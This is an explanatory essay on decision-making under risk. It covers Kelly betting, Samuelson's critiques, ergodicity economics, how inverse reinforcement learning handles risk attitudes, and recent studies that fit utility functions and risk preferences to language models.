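Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is easier to instil than most goals, because trainers can calculate the right answer to each gamble and many degrees of risk aversion would be good enough. They cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which 32 training examples, each used once, were enough to make the language model GPT-4o choose cautiously. They also report that in their own early experiments, risk aversion learned from small gambles carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to gambles with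 astronomically high stakes. Thornley says that those experiments used small models, with around 8 billion parameters, and that he is not confident the result would hold for an AI with seriously misaligned goals.

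## Do repeated gambles settle how much risk an agent should take?

Suppose an agent can bet any part of its money in each of ten rounds. It wins each bet with probability 0.6, and a win pays the amount staked. If it stakes everything every time, its expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, but a single loss leaves it with nothing, and the chance of winning all ten rounds is only 0.6%. If it stakes 20% each time, its expected wealth grows by a factor of only 1.48, but in a long game its money almost certainly grows by about 2% a round. One argument is that when gains compound, the rules of the game determine how cautious an agent should be, whatever its taste for risk.

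### The Kelly fraction

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who gets tips over an unreliable wire and bets on them at even money. Each tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q. Staking everything maximises the gambler's expected money, but if he keeps doing so, he goes broke with probability one. Kelly therefore supposed that the gambler stakes a fixed fraction ℓ of his money each time.

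A win multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + ℓ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − ℓ. The logarithm of his money is therefore a sum, with one term for each bet, so the law of large numbers applies to it. As the share of wins approaches q, the average growth of the logarithm per round approaches

G(ℓ) = q·ln(1 + ℓ) + p·ln(1 − ℓ).

At the maximum, the derivative of G is zero, so q/(1 + ℓ) = p/(1 − ℓ). Multiplying out gives q − qℓ = p + pℓ, and because p and q add up to one,

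ℓ = q − p.

With q = 0.6, the Kelly fraction is 20% and G is 0.0201, or growth of about 2% a round. The table compares the 20% stake with other stakes for an agent that starts with $100.

| Stake each round | Long-run growth per round | Expected money after ten rounds | Money after six wins and four losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $121.90 | $116.23 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $148.02 | $122.31 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $215.89 | $97.58 |
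| 100% | −100% | $619.17 | $0 |

Expected money always rises with the stake, but an agent that regularly stakes more than about 39% loses money in the long run.

Kelly wrote that his gambler's reason for maximising the expected logarithm had "nothing to do with the value function which he attached to his money". In a game that never ends, a gambler who stakes the Kelly fraction will, with probability one, get ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fixed fraction and stay ahead. Kelly then supposed that the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His gains now add up instead of compounding, so the same gambler should be risk-neutral instead of cautious and put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

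Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune.

### Samuelson's objection

Every real game ends, so suppose this one lasts ten rounds and the agent is risk-neutral toward its final money. In the last round, each extra dollar it stakes adds 20 cents to its expected final money, so it stakes everything. To the agent, w dollars before that round are therefore worth 1.2w. This is again linear in w, so the agent also stakes everything in the ninth round and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier one. The argument also holds for a thousand rounds, although the agent is then almost certain to end up with nothing.

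In the 1970s, Paul Samuelson used examples like this to argue against Kelly's advice. The next table shows the best stakes for four agents with different vNM utility functions for final money. Each agent's best stake is the same in every round, however long the game is.

| Utility of w dollars | Best stake | Long-run growth per round | Chance of winning for which this would be the Kelly fraction |
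|---|---|---|---|
| w | 100% | −100% | 100% |
| √w | 38.5% | 0.1% | 69.2% |
| ln w | 20% | 2.0% | 60% |
| −1/w | 10.1% | 1.5% | 55.1% |

Only the agent with logarithmic utility bets the Kelly fraction. The agent with square-root utility gives up nearly all its long-run growth for a small chance of a very large fortune.

The last column illustrates a result from Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025). *The Importance of Unlikely Events* shows that, over a long horizon, an investor with constant relative risk aversion, as all four agents have, invests like a Kelly bettor who has the wrong probabilities. The square-root agent knows that it has a 60% chance of winning each bet, but it bets as if the chance were 69.2%. In a long game it will almost certainly win about 60% of its bets, but the rare games in which it wins about 69% leave it so much richer that they contribute most of its expected utility.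 The risk-neutral agent's expected utility comes from the game in which it wins every bet.

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), Samuelson granted that in a long enough game a Kelly bettor will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". In our game, the Kelly bettor needs about 290 rounds to have a 95% chance of being richer than the square-root agent. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reports that the long run can be "quite long" for risky business ventures, though a moderate number of plays can be enough when risk is low.

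The square-root agent has no reason to switch even then. Its certainty equivalent for the whole game grows by 4% a round with its own stake and by 3% with the Kelly stake. The longer the game, the more the agent would lose by its own standards if it followed Kelly.

Samuelson also argued that an agent should not generally choose whatever will probably leave it better off. Suppose option X has a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, option Y is to do nothing, and option Z has a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. X probably beats Y, and Y probably beats Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X unless X wins $1 and Z loses $1, which has a probability of 26%. The rule therefore ranks X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Kelly betting avoids this circularity because it ranks stakes by their growth rates, but the example shows that probably ending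 up ahead is not enough to justify Kelly betting.

### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

Samuelson once offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. As he tells it in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), one of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money.

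Samuelson proved that this pair of choices can be inconsistent with expected utility theory. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. After 99 bets, one more would lower his expected utility however much he had by then, so he would rather have 99 bets than 100. For the same reason, he would rather have 98 than 99, and so on down to none. The law of large numbers makes an overall loss unlikely across 100 bets, but the largest possible loss rises to $10,000.

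The proof works only if he would refuse the bet at every one of those levels of wealth. The earlier agent, which gets one unit of utility per dollar up to $100 and half a unit per dollar after that, refuses an even chance of losing $20 or winning $30 when it has $100. But it accepts a package of three such bets. The package can gain $90, gain $40, lose $10 or lose $60, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and it adds 1.9 units of utility on average. After the first toss, the agent has either $80 or $130, and at both amounts it would accept a single bet.

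Samuelson warned against applying his theorem where the condition fails, and *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) gives examples of expected-utility maximisers who consistently accept a long series of bets that they refuse singly. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) finds that agents whose absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer accept a given number of favourable bets if their wealth is above a threshold. The colleague's answer may therefore have been rational, depending on his attitude to risk at levels of wealth he didn't yet have.

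Samuelson thought his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. A hundred bets to win $2 or lose $1 have the same low chance of an overall loss as the hundred larger bets, and the most his colleague could lose is $100. If an insurance company doubles the number of ships it insures, it doubles its largest possible loss, but the risk to each owner falls when more owners share the company.

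### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters defends a position close to Kelly's, known as ergodicity economics. A quantity is ergodic when its average over all possible outcomes equals its average over a long time for one individual. Peters (2019) argues in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* that many economic puzzles disappear once we ask whether the quantity we are averaging is ergodic.

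His best-known example is a fair coin toss that raises the player's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. In *The Peters Paradox*, Farmer considers a player who starts with $100. After one toss she has $150 or $60. After two she has $225 with probability ¼, $90 with probability ½, or $36 with probability ¼. Her expected wealth rises by 5% a toss, but one head and one tail together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a toss. After 100 tosses, her expected wealth is about $13,150, and her median wealth is 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all of the expected value.

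Peters and Gell-Mann, in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), show why the effect of risk on long-run growth depends on how gains combine. Extra fluctuation that leaves the expected gain unchanged lowers long-run growth if gains multiply, but has no effect on it if they add. For a proportional gain r, ln(1 + r) is roughly r − ½r², so the growth rate is roughly the average of r minus half the average of r². For Peters's coin, this is 0.05 − 0.1025 = −0.0525, close to the exact −0.0527. Someone who cares only about growth will therefore avoid large proportional swings and look risk-averse.

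In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Adamou extend this to other rules. They look for a function of wealth, v, whose average change over time equals its expected change. An agent that maximises growth then chooses as if v were its vNM utility function. v is wealth itself when gains add up and the logarithm of wealth when they multiply. On this account, Bernoulli's logarithm describes how wealth grows, not how much people enjoy it. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters criticises Bernoulli for also accepting a square-root utility function, which has no such basis when gains multiply. Peters also warns that people can use arbitrary utility functions to justify reckless behaviour.

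If Peters is right, differences in apparent risk aversion may come mostly from differences in circumstances. He writes, "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are". Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) quote and reject this passage in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*.

### Objections to ranking gambles by growth

Peters claims that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity without saying so. Doctor and colleagues answer that it makes no assumption about time. The theory applies even to a choice made only once, and it uses expected utility to rank options, not as an amount that anyone has to receive over time or by pooling winnings with others. They are right about what the axioms require. Peters's arithmetic is also correct, but it concerns the typical growth of wealth, which an expected-utility maximiser need not care about.

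Their second objection is that ranking by growth can give absurd advice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds:

- Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 in every round, so she is sure to end up with a tiny fraction of a cent.
- Process B multiplies her wealth by 10 in every round with probability 0.9999. Otherwise it multiplies her wealth by 10^(−200,000), which leaves her with practically nothing.

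Process A has the higher average growth rate, because even a one-in-10,000 chance of such an extreme loss lowers B's average. But B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving her with $10 million, and almost everyone would prefer B.

A defender of Peters can reply that three rounds are far too few for long-run growth to matter. Over 100,000 rounds, B would lead to roughly ten disasters. But for any fixed number of rounds, we can make the disaster rarer and more extreme until the problem returns. We can use long-run growth to predict the likely outcome only if the game is long enough for rare events to occur about as often as their probabilities imply.

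Even an agent that cares about long-run growth can measure it in more than one way. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing the average growth of the logarithm by its standard deviation. For our bet with a 60% chance of winning, this ratio is about 0.10 at the Kelly stake and rises toward 0.20 as the stake shrinks to nothing, so by this measure the agent should not bet at all. The two measures apply to the same game but give different weight to steadiness, and how much steadiness is worth depends on the agent's preferences.

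Doctor and colleagues add that people spend wealth during their lives rather than just accumulating it, want to avoid temporary drops in income and need more money while raising children. They also cite a study of 2,939 people in 30 countries as one of thousands that have found individual differences in behaviour, including in attitudes to risk. Some work in Peters's tradition allows for such differences. *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems* (2024) adopts his approach to gambles with multiplicative gains but accepts that risk aversion may have other sources and may occur in ergodic environments.

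### Switching people from adding to multiplying

Kelly's gambler should change his behaviour when the rules on reinvestment change. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested whether people do. They gave each of 18 participants 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, to gamble with on each of two days. Participants first watched a series of abstract images change their wealth. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed amount of up to 428 kroner. On the other, each image multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor, from roughly a half to roughly two. Participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles, each an even chance of two images, without seeing the results. At the end, the experimenters picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied them to the participant's wealth.

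The researchers estimated each participant's relative risk aversion, which is 0 for a linear utility function and 1 for a logarithmic one. They also analysed separately the 25 choices a day on which a linear agent and a logarithmic agent would choose differently.

| | Day with adding | Day with multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk aversion that maximises growth | 0 | 1 |
| Most likely value from all choices | 0.15 | 1.15 |
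| Share of the 25 choices that matched the logarithmic agent | 49% | 72% |

Estimated risk aversion was higher in all 18 people when gambles multiplied their wealth than when gambles added to or subtracted from it. The average increase was 1.0, exactly as ergodicity economics predicts. The 25 choices on which the linear and logarithmic agents disagree support the theory less well. On the additive day, a growth-maximiser would choose as the linear agent does, but participants split almost evenly between the two. The risk-aversion estimate of 0.15 for that day therefore relies on fitting a single formula to choices on which the two agents mostly agree.

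In a statistical comparison, a model in which people maximise growth also did better than two rivals. One rival kept each person's risk aversion the same on both days, so it could not have fitted the change. The other was a form of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice. Doctor and colleagues object that it left out the theory's probability weights, which matter even when every chance is one half. The comparison is good evidence that the participants' choices changed, but weaker evidence that they were maximising growth.

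Doctor and colleagues offer another explanation in a comment on an early version of the experiment. Participants received only their final wealth, and the effect of a single choice on it was harder to work out when ten gambles would be multiplied together. People tend to avoid options whose chances they can't judge, so participants may have played safe on that day. Meder and colleagues found no sign that participants had learned the multiplying images less well. A partial replication they mention also found no strong evidence of a difference in how well people could tell the images' values apart, even after a fifth of the learning time. Poor learning is therefore an unlikely cause, but someone can know exactly what each image does and still find it hard to judge the combined effect of ten.

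The experiment also limited each day's payout to between 0 and 2,000 kroner. A ceiling on winnings can make even the linear agent look risk-averse, and repeated multiplication by factors of up to two can reach this ceiling quickly. A floor under losses has the opposite effect, much like an outside option. Meder and colleagues note that the floor matters more when gains are added rather than multiplied, because multiplying by a positive number never makes wealth negative. If participants took the limits into account, both effects would have contributed to the observed shift.

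Meder and colleagues claim only that some people can approximate growth-maximising behaviour under particular laboratory conditions, and they call for replication at several centres. They interpret the shift in risk aversion as the result of each participant applying a stable preference for faster growth to two sets of rules. On that interpretation, the estimated utility functions changed with the environment, but the preference behind them was the participants' own.

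The experiment doesn't show whether people would respond to the rules even if the rules didn't change the payoffs. Suppose the experimenters applied only one gamble, to a participant who had 1,000 kroner. An image that multiplies her wealth by 1.5 would then give her the same amount as one that adds 500 kroner. If she were still more cautious with the multiplying images, neither a fixed utility function for money nor the growth of her wealth in that game could explain it, and habit would be a more likely cause.

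## How do methods that infer goals from behaviour deal with risk?

In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. The usual methods assume that the agent is risk-neutral toward the total reward it collects. If this is false, a method can infer the wrong goal from risky choices, or infer the right goal but still mispredict risky choices.

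### Rewards that add up

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000. Their aims, according to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), were to model how people and animals learn and to obtain reward functions for building machines that behave successfully. Engineers have since used inverse reinforcement learning to guide self-driving vehicles.

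The agent usually acts in a Markov decision process, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action the agent picks. The learner also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent's policy (its rule for picking actions) follows from its reward function. The learner might assume that the agent always takes the best action, or that it takes better actions more often. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most work in the field assumes a risk-neutral agent, although people often are not.

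The standard models assume that an agent is risk-neutral toward its own vNM utility, which is true of every expected-utility maximiser. But they also assume that this utility is a sum of separate rewards for each step, and an expected-utility maximiser's utility need not have that form.

### Two forties or one hundred

Suppose an agent's vNM utility is the square root of the total money it collects, so it takes a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A learner that assumes risk neutrality assigns a reward of 0 to $0 and 100 to $100, and infers that the reward for $40 must be at least 50. Suppose it estimates 55.

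The agent then moves to an environment without chance, where it can collect either $40 twice or $100 once. The learner predicts that the agent will take the two payments, for a total reward of 110. But $80 has a utility of 8.94 and $100 has a utility of 10, so the agent takes the $100.

More data of the same kind makes the error larger. If the learner observes the agent choosing between $40 and many different chances of $100, its estimate of the value of $40 approaches 63.2, so two payments appear to be worth 126.4. The estimate is right for every choice between a single $40 payment and a chance of $100, but doubling it overstates the value of two payments, because the first $40 adds 6.32 units of utility and the second adds only 2.62.

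A learner given only choices between sure payments makes the opposite mistake. The agent ranks sure payments by total dollars, so the learner infers a reward of 40 for $40, which correctly predicts the agent's choices between sure payments. But the learner also wrongly predicts that the agent will prefer the coin toss, with its expected reward of 50, to the sure $40.

Combining the two kinds of data can expose the problem. Suppose the reward for $100 is set at 100. If the agent takes $40 over a 60% chance of $100, the reward for $40 must be at least 60. If it takes $100 over two payments of $40, the reward for $40 must be at most 50. No fixed reward for each payment fits both choices. However, a method that allows for mistakes may treat one of the choices as an error and produce a compromise that fits neither.

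Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, which confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that a more accurate model reduces them. Learning the behavioural model from the same data is also difficult, because we cannot distinguish an agent that seeks a reward from one that avoids the negative of that reward from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner that favours simple explanations will always have unsatisfactory solutions like this available.

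### Which reward functions fit the same behaviour?

Even with a correct behavioural model, several reward functions usually fit the observed behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from a given type of data, even an unlimited amount of it. They assume that the agent ranks gambles by expected total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step.

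One such change is potential shaping. We give every state s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The amount added for entering a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it. Over an endless path, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot influence, so its best policy stays the same.

We can also move reward between the possible results of a single action. Suppose an action tosses a fair coin, with a reward of 100 for heads and 0 for tails. Rewards of 50 and 50, or of −100 and 200, have the same expected value and lead to the same policy. Skalse and colleagues call this redistribution. They prove that the policy of a "Boltzmann-rational" agent, which takes better actions more often according to an exponential formula, determines the reward function up to redistribution and potential shaping. We can infer less from an optimal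 policy, because it only shows which actions are best.

Learners can also use comparisons between trajectories (complete records of states and actions) or between fragments of them. The table gives the results of Skalse and colleagues for such data. The table leaves out rewards for steps that can never occur, since these cannot be inferred from any data.

| Data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
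| Order of sure fragments | At least the scale of the rewards. In some environments, any change that keeps zero and the order of the rewards |
| Order of sure trajectories | At least the scale, and potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state. Possibly more |
| Ranking of gambles over trajectories | Exactly the scale, and potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
| Frequencies of noisy choices between fragments, with a known noise level | Nothing |

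The entry for sure fragments depends on whether the environment allows rewards to add up. If the agent can receive only one payment, the order of fragments shows that $100 is better than $40 and $40 is better than nothing. If it can receive several, and we ignore discounting, preferring $100 to two payments of $40 puts the reward for $40 below 50, and preferring three payments of $40 to one of $100 puts it above 33.3. Longer comparisons narrow the range further, much as trade-offs between this year's and next year's money gave us a scale without any gambles.

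Comparisons of gambles determine the total reward of every trajectory up to rescaling, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies. The shaping potential Φ must be the same at every starting state, because otherwise shaping would change the relative value of trajectories that begin in different states. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a ranking of trajectories that are certain to occur is not enough to find the best policy in an environment that involves chance, whereas most other kinds of data are enough if the environment stays the same.

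Surprisingly, noisy choices can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. In the model behind the last row of the table, the probability of choosing a fragment with total reward G₂ over one with total reward G₁ is

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 0.05, the agent chooses a reward of 60 over a reward of 40 about 73% of the time, and a reward of 100 over 40 about 95% of the time. The frequencies therefore reveal the sizes of the differences, without any gambles. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. There is also no guarantee that an agent's mistakes follow the same scale as its choices among gambles.

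#### Moving to a new environment

Redistribution becomes a problem when the probabilities change. Suppose the coin-tossing action has a reward of h for heads and 100 − h for tails. With a fair coin, its expected reward is 50 for every h. If the coin in a new environment lands heads 90% of the time, the expected reward is 10 + 0.8h, which can be any number depending on h. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, if the data don't rule out redistribution, they put no limit on the expected reward of an action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

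The theorem requires rewards that can depend on the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers rewards that depend only on the present state and the action, where the only remaining ambiguity is potential shaping. Observing the agent in several environments also helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a proof that sufficiently varied transition probabilities guarantee successful transfer, even if the reward function remains partly unknown.

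### Learning a utility function for total reward

None of these results helps with the agent that takes one $100 over two payments of $40 but a sure $40 over the toss. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe such agents with two functions. A reward function r describes the task, and an increasing utility function U describes the attitude to risk. Over H steps, the agent maximises the expected value of

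U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H).

If U is a straight line, this is the standard risk-neutral model. If r is dollars and U is the square root, the model predicts both of our agent's choices correctly. When outcomes are certain, U makes no difference to behaviour.

In this model, an agent's choice can depend on how much it has already collected. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a person who chooses between a sure €50 and a risky action that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the sure €50 if they have nothing, but to take the risk if they already have €1,000. The square-root agent makes the same choices if the risky action is equally likely to pay €150 or nothing. Its expected utility is 7.07 for the sure €50 and 6.12 for the risky action when it has nothing, and 32.40 and 32.77 when it has €1,000.

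Standard methods cannot represent this pattern if the two situations count as the same state. We could add the running total of rewards to the state, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round the rewards in their algorithms.

They also assume that the learner already knows the reward function and only has to find U. This is reasonable when the reward is money, but in many applications the reward is what we want to discover. They leave learning both functions for future work.

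#### One environment or many

Even when the rewards are known, an agent's behaviour in one environment may not be enough to determine its utility function U. The table compares two agents, one with utility w^0.5 and the other with utility w^0.6, where w is total money.

| Choice | Agent with w^0.5 | Agent with w^0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $40 or a 50% chance of $100 | $40 | $40 |
| $40 or a 60% chance of $100 | $40 | gamble |
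| $30 or a 50% chance of $100 | $30 | gamble |

A learner that has seen only the choice in the top row cannot predict the other two. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such failures can occur when either the probabilities or the rewards change alone. Imitation can fail even in the original environment, because a policy that is almost optimal under one utility function that fits the data can be far from optimal under another.

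Observing the agent in more environments reduces the ambiguity. If two utility functions differ at some total, an environment can offer a choice that agents with those functions would make differently, as the 60% chance does here. Lazzati and Metelli prove that U is unique if the learner sees all the agent's deterministic optimal policies for every possible combination of transition probabilities and rewards. No real learner has that much data, so a few environments narrow the set of possible utility functions without reducing it to one.

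One of their two algorithms, CATY-UL, tests a proposed utility function. It calculates how much better the agent could have done under that function in each environment, and accepts the function if the sum of these shortfalls is small. The other, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a function that fits. It starts with a guess and works out how an agent with that utility function would behave. It then lowers the utility of totals that this agent reaches more often than the real one, and raises the utility of totals that it reaches less often. After each adjustment, the algorithm makes sure that utility does not fall as the total rises.

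Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step decision problem with monetary rewards. Ten participants gave answers that depended on how much money they had already collected. This is evidence against models in which only the current state matters, but the sample was small and the participants described their actions instead of playing for money. The result also doesn't show that the participants maximised expected utility. The other five were not necessarily risk-neutral, since an agent with constant absolute risk aversion also ignores what it has already collected.

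TRACTOR-UL worked fastest on the participants' answers when it made very large adjustments. The researchers attribute this to the many utility functions that fit behaviour in a single environment. In simulations with several environments, smaller adjustments could work better because fewer functions fitted.

### Asking better questions

A learner that can design the environment can create informative choices instead of waiting for them. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) starts with a finite list of possible risk attitudes that includes the agent's. In each round, the learner sets the probabilities, watches what the agent does and updates the weight on each attitude.

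Their agents show risk aversion by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, not through a curved utility function. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of losing $100 or nothing. A risk-neutral candidate treats it as a loss of $50. A cautious candidate might treat it as a loss of $75, the average of the $50 expected loss and the $100 loss in the worst half of cases. If we offer a sure loss of $90 instead, both candidates prefer the gamble, so the choice doesn't help us distinguish them. If we offer a sure loss of $60, only the cautious candidate accepts it.

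When the agent accepts the $60 loss, the learner calculates the regret under each candidate, meaning how much worse this choice is than the best one under that candidate. The regret is $10 for the risk-neutral candidate and zero for the cautious one. The learner then multiplies each weight by exp(−η × regret), where η is a learning rate. If the weights start out equal and η is 0.1, the cautious candidate's weight rises to 73%. The risk-neutral candidate keeps some weight, so a single mistake by the agent does not rule it out for good.

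Under technical assumptions, Cheng and colleagues prove that for any two candidate attitudes to risk, some environment distinguishes them, and that the weight concentrates on the true attitude as the number of random questions grows. In simulations, they identified the true attitude much faster with designed questions than with random ones. They suggest using the method in automated investment advice, although a real client's attitude may not be among the candidates.

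*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) presents a new way of choosing pairs of gambles, which aims to make the questions more efficient. Earlier methods of this type chose one of the amounts at random, which can waste a question on an amount that the remaining utility functions value almost equally. The new method assumes that people answer without error, so a wrong answer can permanently exclude the true utility function. For example, if $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, the square-root agent's utility for $40 is 0.632. If it answers the first of our earlier halving questions wrongly, the remaining range is 0 to 0.5, and correct answers to all the later questions would lead us to 0.5.

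*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) addresses mistaken answers. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026), how the person values outcomes and how she weights probabilities are both unknown. The method keeps a set of plausible functions for each and assesses risk using the worst case among them.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

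Researchers can ask language models thousands of questions, which makes these models convenient subjects for such methods. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits utilities to the choices of 23 models, 18 of them open-source, among 500 outcomes described in text. The researchers asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, with the options in both orders. They treated the utility of an outcome x as a random number with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y is

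Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is now the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

They then compared the fitted utility of each gamble with the expected utility of its outcomes. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.5, so a fitted value of 0.4 would be a gap of 0.1. The average size of the gap was smaller in more capable models, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election depends on which Democrat wins. For these implicit gambles, the correlation between the average gap and a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.68.

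A model with a smaller gap is closer to risk-neutral toward its fitted utility, but the average size of the gap does not show its direction. A model that undervalued every gamble by 0.1 would have the same average as one that overvalued half of them and undervalued the rest by that amount. Only the first model would be consistently risk-averse toward its fitted utility. The test also depends on the noise formula, because it converts choice frequencies into distances between utilities. An expected-utility maximiser could fail the test if its mistakes followed a different pattern from the one the formula assumes.

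Accurate predictions of choices among sure outcomes do not solve this problem. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. This is good evidence that the models have stable rankings, but it doesn't show how they would choose among gambles.

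#### Certainty equivalents

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured models' risk attitudes toward particular quantities. In one experiment, models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers asked each question 50 times. The average certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

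The researchers describe 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality even though the gamble has an expected value of 10, probably because the sure amounts were whole numbers. A model that prefers the gamble to 9 tokens but takes 10 tokens over the gamble has an estimated switching point of about 9.5. The mildly risk-averse agent, whose utility is the number of tokens raised to the power 0.9, makes the same choices because its certainty equivalent is 9.26. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish it from a risk-neutral agent.

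Claude Opus 5 did not follow the trend toward risk neutrality: it was more risk-averse than other recent models, and its answers varied more. When the researchers repeated identical questions, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Asking about all the sure amounts together instead of separately changed its certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens but made no difference to the other three models.

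Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the models' attitude to risk from the diminishing value of the good. They argue that a model that maximises the expected amount of a good is probably risk-neutral, because there is usually no reason to think that each extra unit is worth more than the last. But the models may have treated the questions as arithmetic. The researchers attribute the newer models' consistency to more frequent expected-value calculations, and found GPT-5.6 Sol surprisingly insensitive to legal and moral details in the scenarios. They also tested only even chances, and warn that such choices may not predict what a model does as an autonomous agent.

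#### Choosing a portfolio

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose among investments described by expected return and standard deviation, and found risk aversion in all of them. In one example, the options are an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. A risk-neutral investor chooses the second. An investor who subtracts a/2 times the variance from the expected return, where a measures risk aversion, chooses the first if a is above about 4.7.

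Each model had to answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces, so it could not work through a calculation first. This may partly explain why these models looked more cautious than the nearly risk-neutral models in Mikaelson and colleagues' experiment. The portfolio question also gives the standard deviation, which may imply that it should affect the answer.

For models whose internals can be inspected, Buchanan and Foster read utilities directly from the scores that determine the probability of each answer. This avoids estimating the scores from repeated choices, but it still assumes that they are a rescaling of utility. Some of their tests count against this assumption. The models ranked investments consistently, but moving an option to a different place in the menu could change its score, and adding a third, clearly worse investment could change how strongly a model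 preferred one of the original two. The order of preference was therefore more reliable than the distances between utilities, and a model's attitude to risk would appear in those distances. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to show chosen degrees of risk aversion, and its later choices matched the targets closely.

#### When a good fit means little

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits many types of utility function and warns that a function must predict a model's behaviour well before we can read it as a risk profile. But good predictions are not enough. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a version of prospect theory fits GPT-5.1's choices almost perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00. The fitted loss-aversion parameter is 1,000, which would give losses a thousand times the weight of equal gains. DeepSeek-R1 has the same value, so both estimates probably hit the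 upper limit the researchers allowed.

If a language model makes hardly any mistakes, many parameter values can predict the same choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fits five competing theories of choice to language models' decisions about gambles, including expected utility and risk neutrality toward money. When a fitted theory predicts at least 98% of a model's choices, the paper still reports the model's loss aversion and the difference in curvature between gains and losses, but marks these numbers as unidentifiable and does not interpret them.
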